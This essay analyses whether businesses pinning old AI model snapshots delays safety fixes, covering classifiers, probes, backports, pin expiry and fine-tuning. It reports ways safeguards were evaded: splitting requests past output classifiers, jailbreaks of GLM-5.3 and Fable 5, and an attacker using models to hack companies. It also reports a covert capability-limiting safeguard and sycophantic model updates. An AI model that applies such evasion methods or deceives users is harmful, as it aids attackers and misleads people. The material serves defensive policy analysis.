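Unpatched computers harm outsiders too. They let worms such as Slammer spread, and criminals link hijacked devices into botnets, which they control remotely. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) mentions a court warrant that Canada's main intelligence service obtained in June to remove a botnet's malware from servers, home routers and smart devices. With this type of botnet, hackers can make an attack appear to come from an ordinary home.

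The comparison with Windows is weaker for misuse because a criminal has to find and take over an unpatched PC, but can choose to use an old model. If 90% of PC owners install a patch, criminals lose roughly 90% of their targets. Moving 90% of businesses to a safer model protects their users, but a person seeking harmful help needs only one account that still reaches the old version. Fixing only the newest version may therefore do little to prevent misuse unless the developer's classifiers also cover the old ones.

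Updating the consumer app at once would still help, because many people who misuse a model probably don't compare versions and just use whichever one the app gives them. A developer can also close an old version to new customers and keep it open for existing ones, as AWS and Google Cloud already do near the end of a model's life. This would stop people from reaching the old version by opening a new account, though criminals could still use stolen or resold access.

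Delay is more dangerous for ordinary software in one respect, because a published fix can help attackers exploit versions that don't have it yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. The model used fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Producing an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer cost only about $1,000 in computing.

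A closed model's weights are safe from this, but when a developer announces that its new snapshot refuses more requests about some crime, readers can infer that the old version refuses fewer.

### What a delay costs and what it can save

In this invented example, a group of businesses runs products that together give 20 harmful answers a day, and a safety change would cut that to 2. Each day without the change allows 18 extra harmful answers. If fixes become ready evenly through a 30-day cycle, businesses that update monthly wait 15 days on average, which allows 270 extra harmful answers. Keeping the old version for another 180 days allows 3,240 more.

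Waiting can also prevent harm, because the fix itself may be faulty. Let *r* be the harm that the fix prevents each day and *d* the delay in days. The delay then costs *r* × *d*. Let *q* be the chance that waiting exposes a faulty fix before the businesses adopt it, and *L* the loss they and their users would have suffered from the fault. On average, the delay saves *q* × *L*. Waiting pays if

*q* × *L* > *r* × *d*, which is the same as *L* > *r* × *d* / *q*.

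With *r* = 18, a 14-day delay and a 3% chance of exposing a fault, *L* must exceed 18 × 14 / 0.03 = 8,400. The fault would have to do more damage than 8,400 harmful answers.

A fault could be that bad. If the products gave a million answers a day, a fault that spoiled 1% of them would produce 10,000 bad answers on the first day. But a wrongly formatted invoice usually does much less damage than an answer that encourages someone to stop taking their medicine. The businesses have to decide how many such invoices are as bad as one such answer, and they can't get that number from the formula.

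The first days of a delay are probably the most useful, because people notice obvious faults early. OpenAI withdrew both the flattering GPT-4o update and the faulty o4-mini snapshot within about a week. The table divides the same invented delay into two weeks, assumes that most of the 3% chance falls in the first, and adds a further 180 days:

| Period of waiting | Extra harmful answers | Added chance of exposing a fault | Loss needed to justify this period |
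|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 7 | 126 | 2.5% | 5,040 |
| Days 8 to 14 | 126 | 0.5% | 25,200 |
| The next 180 days | 3,240 | 0.5% | 648,000 |

A slow-moving fault, such as one that makes people emotionally dependent, would change these figures because more of the chance would fall in the later weeks. The figures also depend on a business's own testing, since a business that waits without running its own test cases gets less protection from the delay.

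A business that decides for itself when to update will tend to wait too long. It suffers if the fix breaks its product, but the old version's extra harmful answers mostly hurt other people. If only a tenth of that harm comes back to the business as complaints, lawsuits or lost customers, its own break-even loss falls from 8,400 to 840, and it will wait in many cases where its users would be better off with the fix.

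With misuse, *r* can be close to zero for a law-abiding business. If a fraudster can rent the old snapshot from the developer, moving that business to the new version prevents almost none of the fraud. Most of the benefit comes when the developer stops selling the old version to strangers.

### Are newer versions safer?

The example assumes that the new version does less harm, which is often true when a change is aimed at one kind of harm. The October 2025 retraining of GPT-5 Instant greatly improved its answers to people in crisis and, to a much lesser extent, its answers to requests about crime. In OpenAI's tests, the share of answers judged acceptable rose from 72% for the August version to 80% for the October version on non-violent wrongdoing, and from 78% to 83% on violent wrongdoing.

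The smaller gains may matter less than they appear to, because someone planning a crime can rephrase a request and ask again, and a model that still fails one in five hard cases may soon comply. People in crisis generally aren't trying to get around the model's safety training, so better behaviour helps them directly.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found a larger improvement in a test of whether models would try to persuade a user to accept harmful ideas. It tested the March and May 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the June general release. On some of the most extreme topics, including physical violence, the June version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often. Google deprecated the previews as newer versions came out, so businesses probably had little chance to stay on the worse versions.

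New generations of a model don't always improve on the last. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, put the same 400 harmful requests to four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, with no attempt to disguise them:

| Generation | Year of release | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2024 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 11.3% |
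| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 4.6% |

A business that moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have doubled its rate of harmful answers, and one that skipped Gemma 3 would have been better off. In this small study, Mitra ran the test once per model, had another AI model mark the answers, and did not claim statistical significance. When a larger model checked a sample of the answers marked harmful in a related test, it agreed with 74% of those judgments.

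In the related test, Mitra took requests designed to get past one generation's refusals and tried them on the other generations, where they produced harmful answers only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If closed models behave similarly, someone who has learned to get around an old version's refusals would mostly have to start again on a new one. Continuing to sell the old version would save them that work, even if the new version is no safer on average.

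MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which concluded that GPT-5 produced significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o. The group blamed "safe-completion", a method that trains the model to give as much help as it safely can where an older model would have refused. This conflicts with OpenAI's mental health results, but the group may have tested the August version of GPT-5 rather than the retrained one. Its report came out on 14 October 2025, 11 days after OpenAI began releasing the retrained version.

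Counting refusals doesn't settle which version is safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared an older and a newer release from each of four model families. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more. The study put refusals in its least harmful category, so a model could earn a good score by declining to help. A model that refuses less may be helping with dangerous requests, or it may be answering legitimate questions it used to refuse, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

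Older models had the same problem. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) looked at ordinary jobs, such as translation, in which the user's text contains harmful material. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both did worse than the versions before them. Among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the safest also ranked lowest for general performance, which suggests that some of its safety came from being less useful.

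A business therefore can't assume that an upgrade is safer for its own users. But most of the cases where the newer model did worse involve new generations or general updates, so they are weaker evidence against a narrow change that the developer has tested on the harm it is meant to reduce. They also don't justify pinning by default, since a business that never compares the versions won't know which is worse.

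An old version may also be less able to do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can hack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest of these networks. With their hacking safeguards switched off, the two newest models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The older model would therefore probably be of little use to a hacker attacking a similar network, even if it rarely refused.

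Many harms need far less skill. Models from 2024 could already write a convincing scam message or agree with a user's delusion, so for these harms the old version's weaker refusals matter more than its limited ability.

### Don't misusers have open-weight models anyway?

Criminals may not need a developer's old versions, because they can download an open-weight model and often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. If they do this, a rule that forces businesses off old versions costs those businesses money and barely affects crime.

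Evidence from Britain supports part of this objection. On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cybersecurity agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, largely because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

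The illegal resellers complicate the argument. They sell access to models that run on a developer's servers, where the developer still decides which versions are available and what safeguards surround them. Some attackers evidently think closed models are worth paying for, and if old snapshots stay available, resellers may sell access to those too.

Attackers have little reason to look for an old Claude snapshot for routine jobs, because open-weight models can do them for less money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

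Uren describes one such attacker, a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS got hold of his working files and found that he often gave vague instructions and let the AI fill in the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Uren argues that the attacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself.

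That case also shows that changing a model's weights can do little against some misuse. As Uren points out, breaking into a network looks the same whether the hacker is a criminal or a tester the owner hired. A newer snapshot that refused more requests from criminals would also refuse more from testers.

Open models still trail closed ones at the most advanced hacking. In July, AISI estimated that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, six to seven months behind. Some open models are further behind. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when British and American government testers assessed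 it shortly before its planned open release, while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

The objection is therefore strongest for the oldest snapshots. A closed model from a year ago probably offers a hacker little that an open model can't match today. One from three months ago may offer a lot, and a business that pins it can often keep it for a year. If the developer finds a serious weakness in that snapshot soon after release, the existence of open models doesn't justify leaving it unfixed.

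Open models are also easier to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Closed models aren't fully secure either. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. Some attackers may still prefer a closed model because they don't have a computer powerful enough to run an open one.

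Nobody yet knows how much damage capable open models will do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's restricted hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, had leaked in April. He had written that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had changed in the month after its release. Many serious software flaws then came to light in October. Lambert largely keeps to his view but says he is nervous about it, and he now expects a costly period of adjustment for the software industry.

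The hacking results don't settle the question for biology and chemistry, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its comparison. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models were outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones in general ability since January 2026, so they may be close in biology too. But general ability doesn't directly measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A single successful attack could kill many people, so the developer has more reason to close a weak old snapshot to strangers because of biological and chemical risks than because of routine hacking.

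The existence of open-weight models doesn't change the risk to people who use a business's product. A person in crisis who opens a symptom checker isn't looking for the least careful model available, so they would be safer if the business stopped using an old one.

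## Can safety changes be shipped separately from the model?

A business that stays on an old snapshot exposes its users to that snapshot's faults, but switching to a new one may break its product. One compromise is to leave the weights unchanged and update the safeguards around the model for every customer at once. Anthropic does roughly this with Claude Fable 5. The approach works best against misuse with a recognisable subject, such as hacking or biological weapons, and does far less to stop a model from flattering people or giving bad advice. A new safeguard can also break a working product.

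### How classifiers surround a model

Anthropic's current filters grew out of its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may help with in one subject, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate example conversations, and trains smaller models on them to tell allowed content from forbidden content. The 2025 system put two of these classifiers around the main model:

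1. The input classifier read the user's message and blocked it if it looked too risky.
2. If the message got through, the main model began to answer.
3. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it, and could stop it partway.

The output classifier read the answer without the question, so attackers could get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or getting the model to disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic closed much of this gap with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together.

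The disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference suggests that a cleverer attack might reduce accuracy less.

Running a capable classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic now starts with a lighter check called a probe. A probe is a simple formula applied to the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it works on an answer. Because the model already produces these numbers, the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 requests to the classifier, and the full system flagged 50 of every 100,000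 for refusal.

Other developers use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, which ruled out most of the image with quick checks and ran slower ones only on the rest. OpenAI has a fast filter that checks whether a conversation is about biology before a slower model analyzes it.

### Attacks, false alarms and cost

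Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions of its system. They tried to make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
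|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row shows a later build of the 2025 design. The original build refused 0.38% of real requests, or 3,800 in a million, compared with 500 in a million for the newest system. The original also added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the later build cost about as much to run as the original, the newest system adds less than 1%.

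The savings are clearer than the gains in security. Testers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts on the fourth system, and they would have found one or two at the third system's rate. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third or fourth system. But experts outside the paid programme found such a method against the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

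These refusal rates are low partly because the forbidden subject is narrow, and most people never ask about nerve agents. A filter for hacking has to screen a lot of ordinary programming, and most of the requests it wrongly flags come from customers who write software.

### Replacing a classifier

A developer can switch to a new classifier quickly, but it first has to build one. Before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, its staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

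An urgent replacement safeguard in June took less than three weeks. That is fast, but people in danger may need protection sooner, such as a simple rule that sends every message on a subject to another model while staff train a better filter.

Supporting old versions probably takes more work with probes than with a separate classifier. A classifier takes text as input, so it can check answers from any model. A probe uses one model's activations, and the same activation values can mean something different in another model. A developer that protects ten snapshots with probes probably has to train and test ten probes. Training them takes little compute, but each probe could produce different false alarms.

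Older versions can benefit from new safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the improved biology safeguards cover both Fable 5.1 and the older Fable 5. A hospital that had pinned Fable 5 could get fewer mistaken refusals without testing a new model.

### What did a pin on Claude Fable 5 keep fixed?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. The two share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, so Anthropic was already selling safety settings separately from weights.

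Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers too broad so that it could release the model sooner and narrow them later.

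A weaker model is a sensible substitute when the danger comes from ability. A hacker gets less help, and a student who asks an innocent question still gets an answer. But a business that chose Fable 5 for its ability isn't getting what it tested. Over the first two months, its product could have changed several times under the same model name:

| Date in 2026 | What happened to Fable 5 |
|---|---|
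| 9 June | Launch, with most biology and many cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspended the model for all customers after a US government order |
| 1 July | The model returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | The biology classifier let many more requests through, and those it still caught went to Opus 5 |

The July change was large enough to show up in outside tests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model solved 54.8% of a set of software engineering tasks on the first attempt, about ten points less than at launch. Mercor, which runs the benchmark, linked the drop to the new classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Scores on professional services tasks barely moved. A software company that pinned Fable 5 would have seen worse results, while an insurer using the same pin to summarise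 claims might have noticed no change.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a request is blocked, API customers normally receive a refusal with the reason for it, but they can set another model as a fallback. They can let Anthropic pick the substitute, or name up to three models themselves, such as one they have already tested. If Anthropic picks, it can change its choice over time without publishing the full list. A careful business would therefore pin the substitute as well as the main model.

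Once a conversation has moved to a substitute model, later messages usually go directly to that model for about an hour, so one false alarm can affect the rest of a chat even if the user changes the subject. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the business can at least count how often this happens and test the substitute on those cases.

The classifiers also apply when a business buys the model through a reseller. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model refuses significantly more requests than earlier Claude models, and advises customers to treat a refusal as a normal response that their software must handle.

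Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 launched with one of its safeguards hidden from users, which deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which included rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's activations and light fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, some requests run on slightly different weights, so even a promise of fixed weights would have guaranteed less than it seemed to.

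Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the company apologised and made it visible. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. That delay is a real drawback, but a business can detect and work around a refusal, whereas a secretly weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

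Safeguards outside the model can also require data that a business doesn't want to share. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. According to The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation under this rule because the test questions are secret. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, and said eligible customers could avoid retention until the system was ready.

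### Faults that a filter can't easily recognise

A classifier can only catch what it can recognise in the conversation. Instructions for making a poison are usually recognisable, whoever asks for them. Flattery is harder to recognise because it depends on context. "That's a brave decision" may be a fair reply to someone leaving a bad job but a terrible one to someone who has stopped taking their medication. To catch dishonesty, a classifier may have to be more accurate about the facts than the model it is checking.

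A model can also go wrong gradually over a long conversation, agreeing with a frightened user a little more at each turn until it supports a delusion, although no single reply would look alarming. A classifier that reads the whole conversation might detect this, but it would need much the same judgement that the main model lacked.

OpenAI's router for people in distress shows how far a safeguard outside the model can go. Distress is often recognisable, so a filter can find many of these conversations, but replying well still depends on the weights of the model that answers.

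Fixes made in a model's weights also have limits. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained not to flatter people about their business plans might still flatter them about their poems. Moving every business to the newest snapshot would therefore not guarantee that the fault was gone.

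Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement held up on a test the agents had not trained for and in audits with several turns of conversation. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

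Researchers could already measure these faults. A quick way to train away GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would not have helped until someone noticed the problem. For known faults, though, developers may soon be able to produce weight changes much faster than in 2025, and customers' own testing will make up a larger part of the delay.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, used an arrangement much like pinned weights with shared safeguards. It installs a program called a sensor on each computer, and the sensor reads data files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could run the latest sensor or stay one or two versions behind. That choice did not cover the data files, which CrowdStrike sent separately so it could respond quickly to new threats.

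On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data file. A bug in the program that checks these files let it through. CrowdStrike's sensors loaded the file and tried to read memory beyond the data supplied, which crashed Windows. The file affected sensor version 7.11, released that February, and later versions. Customers who had deliberately stayed one version behind received it too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not help the computers that had already crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of Windows devices crashed worldwide. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

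CrowdStrike tried new versions of its sensor software, which customers could pin, on its own machines and then with early adopters before general release. It sent out the data files without a similar staged rollout. Its staff trusted the checks on these files because the company had stress-tested this type of file in March and four earlier releases had worked.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike promised to send each data file to a small group first and widen the release gradually. It also promised more testing, release notes, and a way for customers to choose when and where the files arrive.

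An AI developer would recover from a bad classifier more easily than a software vendor would from an update that stops customers' computers from starting. The classifier runs on the developer's own servers, so restoring the old one ends most of the trouble. But a classifier that blocked ordinary invoices would affect pinned and unpinned customers at the same moment. A policy of updating everyone at once should therefore allow for a rollout over several hours, while the developer monitors refusal rates for different kinds of business.

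AI developers would find it harder to copy CrowdStrike's offer to let customers choose when they receive updates. A CrowdStrike customer that delays a data file mostly puts its own computers at risk. If every AI customer could delay a filter against hacking, a hacker with an account would delay it too. A developer could offer that choice only to businesses it has vetted, or only for filters that protect the business's own users and data.

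### Carrying fixes back to older versions

Web browser makers let businesses delay new features while still getting security fixes. Organisations on Google's extended stable channel for Chrome get new features about every eight weeks, less often than ordinary users, with security fixes in between. Mozilla keeps the features of its Firefox extended support release largely the same for about a year while adding fixes for serious flaws. To do this, engineers backport the fixes, which means they also write them into the older code.

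After the outage, CrowdStrike's engineers added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its data. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that the company was backporting its fixes to every Windows sensor version from 7.11 onward, so customers could keep an older sensor and still get the repair.

A check like this is a small piece of code that does one thing, and older versions usually have a matching place to add it. A model's weights have no such place, because each behaviour depends on a huge number of weights and each weight affects many behaviours. Training adjusts the weights together, so the right change to one depends on the values of the others.

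A weight change that works in a new version of a model can have a different effect when copied to an older one, because the effect depends on the other weights. Suppose a model has only two weights and multiplies them to get a score for how strongly it agrees with the user. In the new version, the weights are 4 and 5, so the score is 20. Training lowers the first weight to 3, and the score falls to 15, as the developer wanted. In the old version, the weights are 2 and 10, so the score is also 20. If the developer lowers the first weight by 1 here too, the score falls to 10. That is twice as far as in the new version, and the old model may now disagree with users who are right.

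A developer can sometimes take the weight changes that training made in one model and add them to another model built from the same base, but the result is unreliable. The changes can't be added directly between models of different sizes, because their weights don't correspond one to one.

A developer can reuse the training method. It could train the old model on the examples that corrected the new one. The methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one used to develop them, so a method may carry over to another model even when the weights don't.

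Repairing an old snapshot would produce a new one with its own name, and businesses would still have to test it. The testing might be easier, because the repaired snapshot might differ from the old one much less than the developer's latest model does. None of the developers whose version rules appear in the earlier sections promises to release repaired snapshots. Each would take staff time, safety tests and server capacity, so a developer might offer them only for its most widely used snapshots.

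Researchers at Anthropic have also studied a method that, during a model's initial training, confines knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses to modules that a developer can switch on or off. This could make it easier to remove dangerous knowledge without disturbing the rest of the model. The method is less suited to reducing flattery, which can appear in a conversation about anything.

### Expiring pins, urgent overrides and early testing

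If a fault lies in the weights and the developer won't repair the old version, customers eventually have to move to a newer one. A developer could make a pin expire a fixed time after it releases a safety change, instead of when the old model is retired. A 30-day limit would give a business time to finish testing without letting it ignore the change for a year. In the earlier invented example, where the old version caused 18 extra harmful answers a day, a year's delay would allow 6,570 of them and a 30-day delay 540.

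Frequent expiry dates would strain businesses. If each of GPT-4o's five major updates in about a year had set a 30-day deadline for leaving the previous version, customers would have had to migrate about every ten weeks. The developer would have to reserve these deadlines for serious faults and could combine smaller corrections into one release.

Some dangers can't wait 30 days. A developer then needs a rule for overriding pins, and customers need to know beforehand what would trigger it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes part of such a rule for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It would score each one on four questions:

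- How much does it let an attacker do that other available tools don't?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does an attack take?
- How easily can other people find the method?

For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that enables a devastating attack on a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal doesn't specify whether Anthropic could withdraw a pinned version or how long customers would have to switch. It also doesn't cover faults like flattery, which can occur without an attacker.

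The shutdown of Fable 5, which led to the proposal, shows what happens without an agreed scale. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone. Businesses that had pinned Fable 5 lost access for more than two weeks.

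Anthropic's later tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the jailbreak would have scored low on the first of the four questions. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The replacement classifier blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Even a crude filter on that one behaviour would have harmed customers much less than losing the whole model.

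A developer can also apply a change to new customers first. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it stopped letting new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, because people had used this ability for distillation. Existing accounts kept the ability but will lose it with future models. This avoided breaking current customers' software, although anyone with an older account could continue distilling.

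Businesses would need less time after a release if they could start testing beforehand. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both. A developer could give business customers a candidate snapshot two weeks before the 30-day period starts. It would have to choose those customers carefully, since early access to a safeguard also gives attackers time to look for its weaknesses.

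Classifiers allow a safer preview. In its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic and recorded what it would have refused, without using it to block anything. A developer could run the same trial for each business and report which of its requests the new classifier would stop. The business would learn about false alarms in advance without getting a copy of the classifier to experiment on.

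## What happens to fine-tuned models and copies that customers run themselves?

Fine-tuning a model also pins it, because the fine-tuned model stays on one snapshot and misses later fixes to the base model. The developer can't switch the customer to an updated version, as it could if the customer used an alias, because no updated version exists until someone repeats the customer's training on the newer base.

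Customers often train only a small addition to the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the base weights *W* stay fixed and training produces a correction *D*, so the finished model runs on *W* + *D*. *D* is the product of two narrow tables of numbers. For a layer of 4,000 by 4,000 weights (16 million), a rank-16 correction uses two tables of 64,000 numbers each, which together are 0.8% of the layer's size.

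The customer can't safely keep *D* and put a corrected base under it, because training chose *D* to suit the old weights.

### Where customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January. Once they can no longer train new models, customers who want corrected weights will have to give up their fine-tuned model and put their instructions and examples into the prompt of a newer one.

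Microsoft keeps fine-tuned models on Azure for longer. Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot can run until October 2027, a year after the base model retires. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens (pieces of text) through fine-tuned versions of these two models.

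| Service | What customers can fine-tune | When new training stops | When the fine-tuned model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models such as GPT-4.1, for existing customers only | 6 January 2027 | With its base |
| Azure (June 2026 schedule) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and smaller versions; existing customers only once the base retires | At least six months after the base retires | A year after the base retires |
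| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash; previews for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite began in June 2026 | For new users, a month before the base retires (May 2026 rules) | With its base, in Google's 2025 retirements |
| Amazon Bedrock | Supported models that are not yet in their notice period | When the notice period starts, usually six months before the end | With its base |

Customers can't always fine-tune a newer base model by the time the old one is due to retire. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in production wrote in April 2026 that the base model was due to shut down on 17 June. At the time, Google did not offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. By May, Google Cloud had postponed the shutdown to October at the earliest. On 22 June, five days after the shutdown date in the post, it opened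 its first two Gemini 3 models to fine-tuning, both from the cheaper Flash line.

### Moving to a newer base

Suppose the insurer fine-tuned its claims assistant on 400 examples of good summaries, and the developer has since released a safer base. The move might go like this:

1. Choose a base that the service lets customers fine-tune, in a region where the insurer may process health data.
2. Review the 400 examples. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Some may contain outdated policy terms. If the old model wrote any of the answers, they could teach its faults to the new one.
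3. Upload the examples and start training. Google recommends its default settings for the first attempt. The insurer should save intermediate versions in case the last one isn't the best.
4. Run the 2,000 test cases on the old fine-tuned model, the new fine-tuned model, and the new base with a good prompt. The base may do well enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary.
5. Test the new fine-tuned model for the harm that the developer's fix was meant to reduce. The developer's published scores describe the base, so they don't settle this.
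6. Try the new model on a small share of real claims, then switch.

Training may be the cheapest part. On Azure, Microsoft has offered a trial deployment for comparing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, with free hosting for 24 hours and the usual per-token prices. Microsoft doesn't guarantee where the trial's data stays, so an insurer might not be able to use it for health records.

The new model may also cost more to run and do the job less well. In the forum post *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a customer that extracts data from documents reported 99% accuracy with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 96.5% with 2.5 Flash and 95% with 2.5 Flash-Lite. Switching to either would have more than tripled its errors. Before fine-tuning, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash had both scored 91%, so comparing the base models would not have revealed the loss. The customer also said that output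 from 2.5 Flash cost about six times as much as output from 2.0 Flash. These are one customer's own figures.

### Does harmless training weaken refusals?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose in every case:

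| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
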